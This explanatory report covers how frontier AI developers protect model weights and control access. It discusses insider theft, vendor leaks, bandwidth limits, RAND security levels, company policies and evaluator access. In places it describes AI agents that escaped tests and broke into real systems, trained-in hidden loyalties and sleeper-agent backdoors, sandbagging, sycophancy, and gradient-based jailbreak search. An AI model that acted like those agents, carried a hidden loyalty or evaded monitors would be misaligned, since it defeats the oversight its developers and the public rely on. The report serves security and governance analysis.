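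Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defence, but if the claim was true, many people besides Ding could have leaked the documents, and a lot of them could have opened the files without looking suspicious. A year of uploads to a personal account is a much clearer warning sign than opening a file.

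Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about its Grok chatbot to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reports that a judge temporarily barred him from any generative AI role at OpenAI the next month. Such an order prevents possible damage while a case continues and doesn't settle who is right. Li denies wrongdoing, and the claims against him are still allegations.

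xAI sued OpenAI as well, and lost. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit permanently, because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential or that its engineers knew he might have done so. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets, according to CNA's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. The suit against Li himself was still pending in June, and no later ruling appears to be public. The reported claims against him don't mention weights.

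Lin also pointed out that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work. This limits what any company can do about the problem. Engineers remember much of what they learn on the job, so a rival can gain from hiring them even if nobody copies a file.

### Employees recruited or coerced

A recruited employee has the same access as one acting alone, and also has a buyer who may know exactly what to ask for. A state could instead threaten an employee's relatives or blackmail the employee with a personal secret. None of the AI cases described here involves proven recruitment or coercion.

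In 2022 a court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He was sentenced to 42 months in prison.

OpenAI tries to prepare its staff for such approaches, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried. In one training scenario, a stranger who keeps appearing at a playground with a child turns out to be a spy. Staff at Anthropic and Google have had similar warnings. The warnings show that the companies are worried about such approaches, but not how often they happen. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the newspaper that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but the article gives no evidence for that ratio.

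Watt was referring to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer on OpenAI's product team. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in an executive conference room. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there. On 5 October he returned and inspected the area around the television, and staff later found a similar recorder in a bag with his identification, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

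On 27 October a grand jury indicted him for intercepting conversations about OpenAI's business, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. It didn't charge him with espionage or with stealing trade secrets.

Prosecutors have also alleged in court filings that a member of the Saudi royal family urged Alfozan to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he agreed to leave once his OpenAI shares had vested. They say he had a one-way flight to Riyadh booked for three days after his arrest, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. In November they added that he had recorded dozens of OpenAI conversations during September, transcribed them with AI and uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that he denies stealing trade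 secrets for Saudi Arabia.

In The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026), his lawyer William Pernik said the allegations "appear wholly out of character". He said the charge concerns only recording and that nobody had shown the defence any evidence of spying or theft. He also objected to the attention paid to his client's origins, saying "where someone was born is not evidence of anything".

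The spying theory has since weakened. In mid-November prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. At a hearing on 24 November, they said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer might have such material for ordinary reasons, so possession alone doesn't prove theft. Judge Alex Tse granted bail on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. The court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

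Even if the prosecution is right about the recordings, the OpenAI engineer might have made them for a foreign government, for his next job or for some other reason. OpenAI found no indication that anyone had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*.

Staff found the recorder by looking behind a television. Alfozan had allegedly already searched OpenAI's internal systems for executives' calendars and meeting rooms, but the company seems to have connected those searches to him only after the recorder was found. Investigators can use a log of such searches to identify a suspect, but the log won't trigger an alert unless someone has decided in advance what counts as suspicious.

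### Contractors and vendors

Developers give outside firms access to models for testing, data work and customer projects. The developers often don't choose the people who use this access, and they may not control the computers those people use.

In the clearest public case, members of a private Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models got into Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had limited the model to about a dozen named partners and some 40 other organisations because of its skill at cyberattacks. The channel members got in through an outside vendor's environment, after guessing the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier addresses, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

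Guessing an address shouldn't be enough to get into a restricted model. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member of the group that got into Mythos worked for an Anthropic contractor and so already had some access. The group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Two of Anthropic's outside connections therefore contributed to the incident, and nobody had to break into Anthropic itself.

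The group used the model regularly for two weeks and demonstrated it live to Bloomberg. It said it acted out of curiosity, and Bloomberg reported that it hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access and had found no breach beyond the vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

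The group used the model without authorisation, but nothing reported suggests that it got the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the group's access by closing accounts, which would be impossible with a copied model. But nothing public suggests that Anthropic had noticed the group before Bloomberg contacted the company. Two weeks is a long time for someone with worse intentions to use a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

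David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies, so a leak was bound to happen. That inference is reasonable given the numbers. He also said that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was that a group of hobbyists had done so.

### Outsiders with stolen credentials

An outsider who logs in as an employee can do whatever the employee's account allows, so the harm from a stolen password depends on how much that account can access. Some OpenAI staff had long complained that employees' accounts could access too much.

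Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described these complaints to Reuters, in a report that NDTV carried. Some staff had raised concerns with leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. A few came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

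OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. It keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and says the shared repository contains only part of its code and no model weights. Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes. OpenAI says it now does. One source said that in August the executive leading a new security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto it.

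Most of the critics are anonymous, and some of their complaints concern past practices, but later events support two of the complaints. OpenAI itself reported that the Hugging Face break-in began with weaknesses in its own test environment. The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reach internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and took steps to prevent similar attacks. Both sides of the argument could be right, since a company can guard its weights well while leaving its methods exposed.

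In 2023, an intruder took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI, which said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, later shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members. In it, he warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. The public accounts of the hack don't attribute it to China.

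In late October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. But Anthropic described the data as some business contacts and basic user account records. Neither company has mentioned model weights.

### Has anyone stolen a closed frontier model's weights?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights. Ding took hardware and software secrets, the recordings in the Alfozan case are of conversations, and the Mythos group used a model without copying it. The closest examples are the leaks of Meta's LLaMA and of a Mistral model, but Meta had already given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers.

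This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A state that stole weights would have a strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim might not know about it. The public learned about the Mythos group because its members talked to a journalist. When Anthropic contacted two organisations that its models had broken into, neither had noticed the break-in.

Weights are very large files, and developers have strong reasons to guard them more closely than documents or meetings, so the people in these cases may have taken other things because those were easier to reach. If so, the cases are better evidence of the weak points around the models than of how many people would like to have the weights.

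### Company leaders

Leaders differ from the other groups because they can authorise their own access. A chief executive can decide who uses a new model, which safeguards apply and who reads the logs. Stix and colleagues worry that a few people with sole use of a very capable model could gain power without any outside check.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could help a small group seize power illegitimately. Anyone attempting this has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. If AI systems could do most of these people's work, a small group would no longer need their consent. The people seizing power might be a company's leaders, a head of state or military officials.

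"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally. They could keep exclusive access to capabilities useful for a coup, such as planning, weapons design and hacking. They could also give models hidden loyalties, so that a model appears to serve everyone while advancing one person's interests.

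A hidden loyalty could work like a backdoor. Someone who controls training could add examples in which the model favours a particular person under certain conditions and otherwise behaves normally. If the model later writes code and training data for its successor, it could pass the loyalty on. Governments and armies might eventually use models that all share this loyalty, years after the original training run.

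Parts of this are technically plausible, since the "sleeper agents" experiment produced models with roughly this kind of hidden behaviour. The instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism in Grok 3 was cruder because it was only in the system prompt. A loyalty trained into the weights would be harder to find, but harder to create reliably, since later training might weaken it or make it show up in the wrong situations. Nobody has publicly documented a company leader trying this.

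The coup scenario also needs a model that can replace large numbers of skilled people, and a lead that lasts long enough to use it. A serious objection is that if rivals have similar models within a few months, they could use them to help defend against the leader's model. Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months supports this objection. However, the estimate covers only released models, and a company could keep a better one to itself. The lead might also grow if the model sped up the company's own research. The main disagreement is probably whether the lead would grow faster than rivals could catch up, and no current evidence settles it.

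Employees who notice a plot might report it, and OpenAI's staff have been willing to talk to reporters. But this protection depends on how many people know. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a plot has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, if 50 people know, but only about 23% if five do. Automation could shrink the group from 50 to five if an AI system did the work of the other 45, and that system may not report the plot.

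Even with a very capable model, its owner would still need computing power, electricity and control of physical forces to seize power, and a government could send police to a data centre. That makes a coup by a company acting alone much harder to picture than one with help from inside a government. Davidson and colleagues' concern about heads of state is more troubling because a head of state already commands some of those forces.

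Protecting a model from spies can make this problem worse. Ding's thefts and the Mythos incident are reasons to limit access to a few people, but a rule that only limits the number of users also leaves fewer people who could report a leader's abuse.

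## How do developers restrict and monitor access?

A developer needs to let many people and agents use a model while making it hard for any of them to copy, change or misuse it unnoticed. Locking the weights away could keep them very safe, but then nobody could train, test or sell the model.

### Controlling who gets in

Each copy of the weights is another target for thieves, so RAND advises developers to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, and to search their networks for stray copies. Otherwise, a thief could avoid the well-guarded copy and steal one that a researcher left on a test machine. But a developer with many customers still has to load the weights onto many servers.

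Under the principle of least privilege, each account can do only what its owner's job requires, so a hacker who takes over a recruiter's account can't use it to access the model. This doesn't stop engineers who work on the weights from misusing them, and the protection weakens if people keep their old permissions when they change teams.

According to RAND, most work with model weights doesn't require unrestricted read access, so staff can use an interface that runs their experiment and returns only the result. A bug in the interface could still expose the weights, and someone who can send it enough queries could distil the model by training another one on its outputs.

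For the most sensitive actions, such as exporting weights, a developer can require a second person's approval, so that one disloyal employee or stolen account is not enough to carry them out. If 1 in 200 people with access were malicious or compromised (the high rate in the earlier invented example), the chance that both of two people picked independently at random were would be 1 in 40,000. The real protection is weaker because an insider can ask a friend to approve the request, a busy colleague may approve it without reading it, and one hacked server can compromise many accounts at once. A chief executive could also order someone to approve.

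Hardware keys protect against stolen passwords. Each key is a small device holding a secret that never leaves it. When the owner logs in, the device uses the secret to sign a one-time challenge from the website. The signature works only for that site's real address, so a fake login page can't use it. RAND suggests that staff use the key for every sensitive action, or at least for any action more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, after the last check. The key doesn't protect against a dishonest owner, and malicious software on the owner's laptop may still act after a genuine login.

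An AI agent can't press the button on a physical security key, so it usually logs in with a token stored in software. Developers can make these tokens expire after minutes or hours. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used logins that people had left in public view. Those logins would have been useless if they had expired. Expiry helps less against an agent that finds a token while it still works, or an insider who can request a new one.

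### Watching what people do

Logs record who did what and when. RAND recommends storing them in a system that lets nobody edit past entries, which makes it harder for an intruder to erase the evidence. Often the bigger weakness is that nobody reads the logs. One of the intrusions by Anthropic's models took place in April 2026, but the company found it only in late July, when it began reviewing transcripts it already had. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

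Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It calls this "eyes on everything". AI could review far more records than people can, but the reviewing model might make the same mistakes as the models it watches. The log of an engineer's permitted work also looks much the same whether or not the engineer is honest.

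Disk encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing provides much of the missing protection. The processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area that even the server's administrator can't read. To get the decryption key, the processor sends a signed fingerprint of the software it is running to a separate key server, which releases the key only if the fingerprint matches an approved version.

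Confidential computing protects the weights from a cloud provider's employee or a hacker who controls the rest of the server. It doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw or an attacker can approve new software, and it doesn't stop anyone from misusing the model through its normal interface. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production.

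### How long would it take to copy the weights out?

Because weights are so large, a developer can also make them slow to copy by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. The 1.05-terabyte model from the earlier server example contains 8.4 trillion bits, which would take about 23 hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second and about 97 days at 1 megabit a second.

The limit has to cover all outgoing traffic combined. If it applied to each server separately, a thief who controlled 100 servers could send a different piece of the weights from each and finish in 23 hours instead of 97 days. Even under a combined limit, a thief who first shrank the weights to half their size would need about 49 days. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive.

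Slower copying helps mainly because it gives the developer more time to notice the transfer and cut it off while the thief has only part of the model. A thief who isn't interrupted still gets the whole file, whether it takes 23 hours or 97 days. If a theft at 1 megabit a second went unnoticed for three months, as that April intrusion did, the thief would have over 90% of the weights. The delay has some value by itself, since the best open models would be catching up in the meantime, but a state that wanted the model for a weapons programme might not mind waiting.

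In RAND's interviews, some experts thought bandwidth limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views could be right, but for different systems. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, which is enough for a research team reading a model's answers but far too little for a service with millions of users, or for engineers moving checkpoints between data centres.

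### RAND's five security levels

How many of these measures a developer needs depends on who is trying to get in. Anthropic and outside critics now judge this using a scale from RAND's 2024 study. The study lists 38 attack vectors (ways to steal weights) in nine categories, ranging from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins. Attackers have already used most of these vectors successfully against real organisations.

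RAND (2024) divided attackers into five classes by their resources and asked experts how likely each class was to succeed with each method. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance. These figures are for one attempt against a company with only basic security, so an attacker who keeps trying has better odds.

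Each security level (SL) describes the protection needed against one class of attacker, and includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs; a second login factor; encryption of the weights where possible |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; hardware keys; outside security reviews |
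| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central weight storage; restricted interfaces; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated weight storage; confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of security |

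SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Excellent software security also can't make up for poor staff vetting, because a thief will use whichever route is open.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

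The levels may also give less protection than they did then, because attackers now have much better AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A criminal group with a model that can write exploits may be able to do what RAND's experts expected only states to do. A company that put every SL3 measure in place in 2024 might therefore no longer be safe from the attackers SL3 is supposed to stop.

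### Where do companies stand in 2026?

According to RAND, none of the measures it considered most urgent was in wide use in 2024, but companies could put all of them in place within a year. These measures included reducing the number of people with access to the weights and gathering copies of the weights in a few monitored systems.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* now puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to capable states. It credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its systems and limits outgoing data, but it enforces that limit in the network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them. The essay cites no audit for its SL3 estimate, which is best treated as an informed outsider's judgement.

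Anthropic's own claims are vaguer but broadly consistent with that estimate. Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Its warning about Mythos 5 and highly capable states is also consistent with the estimate.

SL3 may be too generous a rating for Anthropic's protection against insiders. Despite the similar name, the company's ASL-3 Security Standard is its own benchmark, separate from RAND's SL3. It originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to cover. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (staff who work for a government or under pressure from one), and called this a minor revision. An engineer who knows the security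 systems well and acts alone could be a threat that SL3 covers but ASL-3 excludes, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

Anthropic's security improvements may also arrive later than the models that need them. Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends roughly SL4 for models that can do this. But it aims to broadly strengthen its internal systems by July 2027, and to have completed only "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list by then. It also doubts that isolated networks, a central part of SL5, will be feasible within one to two years.

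### What have the companies promised?

In its original policy, from 2023, Anthropic made what it calls if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights, if a model reached a certain capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on 8 July, includes SL4 only in those recommendations.

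Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the most access couldn't use the developer's models to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require an internal usage policy and controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from getting around it. This would address the danger of leaders authorising their own access, but Anthropic has not committed to taking these measures unilaterally.

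Its reason is that if a careful developer paused, less careful ones would be left in the lead. But if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to hold itself to a similar standard and to delay development if necessary. That condition would be hard to meet in 2026 because the race is close.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also fears that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Six weeks after the change, Meta replaced its instruction to stop developing a model at its highest risk threshold with an instruction to "develop with mitigations", though there's no evidence that Meta was following Anthropic.

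Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model at the High threshold gets tighter controls on access to its weights. Oddly, Meta makes a weaker promise for models at the more dangerous Critical threshold, where it commits to such controls only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta's baseline controls are meant to protect weights from both internal and external attackers, but it promises them only for models it releases.

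METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares 12 companies' policies and quotes both OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. OpenAI requires security controls during development for models that reach its High threshold, and further safeguards during development for those that reach Critical. Google DeepMind sets thresholds for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The last two are especially relevant to models that a company uses internally.

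The table shows when the main promises begin.

| Company | During development or internal use | At release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed | All released models covered in Risk Reports, published every three to six months |
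| OpenAI | Security controls at High; further safeguards at Critical | Safeguards against severe harm at High |
| Google DeepMind | Conditions for halting development | Conditions for halting deployment |
| Meta | Tighter weight access at High and Critical; regular assessments of internal use, shared with authorities "as appropriate" | A published report on risks and safeguards; baseline weight security |

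Most of the internal promises depend on whether a model crosses a capability threshold or the company judges it riskier than earlier ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that some internal versions may never undergo the tests that would show whether they had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's 30-day rule covers only misalignment and automated research, so it wouldn't apply to a helpful-only version that was dangerous because it would assist with biological weapons, even though a thief might want that version most.

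Safeguards built for customers can also miss people who use the same models in other ways. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025 but didn't apply the filters to contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August Risk Report, along with an internal model that it has no plans to release. Its reporting rules therefore led Anthropic to disclose the gap, but only after contractors' conversations had gone unfiltered for 11 months.

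### What changed after the summer of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls after their agents attacked real systems. OpenAI restricted access to its research model's weights, extended its monitoring and reportedly moved engineers to security work.

Anthropic set out its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Besides the new monitors and the rules for outside testers, the response includes stronger sandboxes and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). Anthropic also assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

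These efforts are substantial, but the number of engineers doesn't show how much harder an attack has become. Most of the announced changes concern agents that escape from tests, and these monitors and sandboxes would do much less to stop an engineer with legitimate access from copying the weights.

Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not reveal how badly its models would behave. It has therefore added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without breaking the rules. Anthropic also says that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

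### What does tighter access cost?

Security slows research, much more so at the higher security levels. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to roughly the low tens. Others called this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Meta likewise says that strictly limiting access to the weights of its Critical models is incompatible with active development, because a broader team has to work with the model.

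Restricted interfaces can reduce the conflict, since a researcher who can run experiments through them doesn't need permission to copy the weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company cuts the number of people who can copy weights from 2,000 to 50, and the other 1,950 each lose 5% of their working time to slower tools. Together they lose about 98 years of staff time annually. If 1 in 10,000 people are malicious or compromised, the change removes direct access from about 0.2 such people on average. If the rate is 1 in 200, it removes direct access from almost 10.

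If each of them would otherwise have stolen the weights that year, the company spends 500 years of staff time per theft prevented at the low rate and 10 years at the high rate. Either amount is justified to protect a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. But 500 years is probably too much for a model that anyone will be able to match with a free download in a few months.

A company can therefore save a lot by applying the strictest controls only to its most dangerous models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that developers list every model they use internally, including helpful-only versions and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. They would then apply roughly SL4 security, which protects against leading state groups, to any model riskier than their best public one. This would disrupt fewer people than moving the whole company to SL4, and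 the company could learn what works before extending the controls further. But the list would have to be complete, and derivatives made for small research projects are easy to overlook.

Narrower access also means that fewer people can notice abuse by a company's leaders. But a company can restrict who may copy a model without hiding how it uses the model. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and lets staff anonymously report breaches of its policy to more than one possible recipient. A developer could go further by giving a few dozen people access to the weights and letting a much larger group inspect the records of who uses the model and for what.

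## On what terms do outsiders get deeper access?

Unlike employees who inspect a developer's records, independent evaluators, vetted customers and governments don't work for the developer, but they usually need its permission to use anything beyond the public version of a model.

### What do evaluators need?

An evaluator who can only send prompts can prove that a model has a fault by finding a prompt that triggers it, but can't prove that the model has none, because there are too many possible prompts to try. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that auditors need deeper access. They also warn that an auditor who sees only final outputs can't test a model separately from its filters, so a harmless answer may be due to a classifier that wouldn't protect a stolen copy. And a developer that learns the test questions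 can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault.

As far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside auditors of leading closed models had worked with only black-box access and a few documents. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues found that some evaluators had more time and could read the raw chain of thought. Reading it helps them tell whether a model is unable to do a task, refusing, or deliberately answering poorly. But Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can run existing benchmarks and look for obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

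The access an evaluator needs depends on the question, as this table, based on both papers, shows.

| Question | Access needed | What prompts to the public version would miss |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are the model's skills at their limit? | A helpful-only version, with classifiers off | Skills hidden by refusals and filters |
| How likely is a rare answer? | Logits or probabilities | Behaviour too rare to appear in a small sample |
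| Can an automated search find a jailbreak? | Gradients | Attacks that no person would think of typing |
| What does the model represent internally? | Activations | Knowledge or deception that doesn't show in its answers |
| Can a suppressed skill come back? | Fine-tuning | Skills that safety training has only hidden |
| How good are the filters by themselves? | Direct access to the classifiers | Weaknesses masked by the model's own refusals |
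| Where did a fault come from? | Training data, documents, internal test results | The developer's mistakes and shortcuts |

Logits save the most work when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives one dangerous answer to a prompt once in 10,000 times. A black-box tester would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.95. A tester with the logits can calculate the 1 in 10,000 directly, by converting them to probabilities and multiplying those of the answer's successive tokens. This calculation covers only one exact wording, though, and a model can phrase the same advice in many ways.

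Gradients show which small changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely, so they can guide an automated search for attacks. Researchers have to use approximations with text because a prompt can't contain half a word. The attacks they find often look like gibberish. An attacker doesn't necessarily need the target's own gradients, because attacks developed on open models have worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Evaluators therefore have reason to search this way even if a developer will only ever sell black-box access.

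Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, to explain why activations are valuable. An evaluator who is worried that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently, but can only prompt it, has to compare many answers. An evaluator with access to activations can train a small classifier to guess the user's stated politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though the information might be there in a form that the classifier misses.

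*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum every auditor should get. Black-box results describe how the system behaves, the method works whatever is inside the model, and it exposes fewer secrets than deeper access. This is a good argument when auditors are checking whether a hiring tool discriminates against applicants, but a much weaker one when they are assessing what a thief could do with the weights. According to Hurel and colleagues, evaluators and developers still don't agree on what "minimum access" means.

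### Can evaluators look inside without taking the model away?

Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors a restricted API, similar to the one RAND recommends for staff. Auditors could write and debug their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. The developer would have to check what the API returns, because an auditor who receives both an activation and the product of that activation and a weight can recover the weight by division. For work that doesn't fit an API, auditors could use a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

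An evaluator who works for several companies might also carry one company's methods to another. Casper and colleagues think employees may be a greater risk, because developers regularly recruit from one another. Financial auditors handle clients' secrets under confidentiality clauses, common standards and legal bans on conflicts of interest. AI evaluation has no established equivalent yet, so developers have to rely more on their own arrangements.

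The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues lists suitable controls. These could be combined for, say, an outside firm that will spend 20 working days testing an unreleased model's hacking skills and needs a helpful-only version, with permission to fine-tune it on exploit code.

| Stage | Technical controls | Procedural controls | Contractual controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and agreement | An API limited to the agreed tests | Vetting of the firm; screening of its staff; approval of only the access the tests need | A check of the firm's own security; protection of trade secrets; a ban on collecting outputs for distillation |
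| Setting up | Hardware keys; least privilege; protected hardware for any work on the weights | Security training | Shared security standards |
| Testing | Isolated fine-tuning; no way to export the model; watermarked outputs | Session logs; reviews of query patterns; alerts for unusual activity | Deadlines, in hours, for reporting dangerous discoveries; duties to report breaches; legal protection for good-faith research |
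| Ending access | Credentials that expire automatically | A checklist for closing accounts; checks that access has ended | A fixed end date; destruction of data; a search for dormant accounts |

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls and treat the contracts as a joint responsibility. This is sensible because the firm can't limit what the developer's API returns, but the firm still has to protect its logins. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft, used them to reach Salesloft customers' data, and searched that data for more credentials.

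Some risks would last beyond day 20. The developer can close the accounts, but it can't easily confirm that the firm has destroyed every transcript, and the testers will remember what worked. The version fine-tuned on exploit code may be more dangerous than the one the firm received, so the developer has to delete or guard it.

Session logs also create a conflict between security and independence. They help the developer catch a dishonest tester, but they also reveal the test questions, which the developer could use to train the model to pass. A separate security team could read the logs and keep them from the people who train the model, but outsiders would have to trust the company to maintain that separation.

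### How do vetted customers get fewer safeguards?

Vetted customers want to use the dangerous skills that evaluators look for. The first partners to use Claude Mythos Preview got it through Project Glasswing. Anthropic chose organisations with code so important that a successful attack on it could be catastrophic, and announced on 2 June 2026 that it was admitting more organisations.

In October Anthropic opened its Mythos models to a much wider group. Its *Cyber Verification Program* page sets out the current terms and describes three tiers.

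| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals with paid accounts | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins to test security; writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
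| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a credit for finding a published vulnerability. Smaller firms can instead show that they have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and have done recent work. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without new approval for current models, according to the earlier October text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

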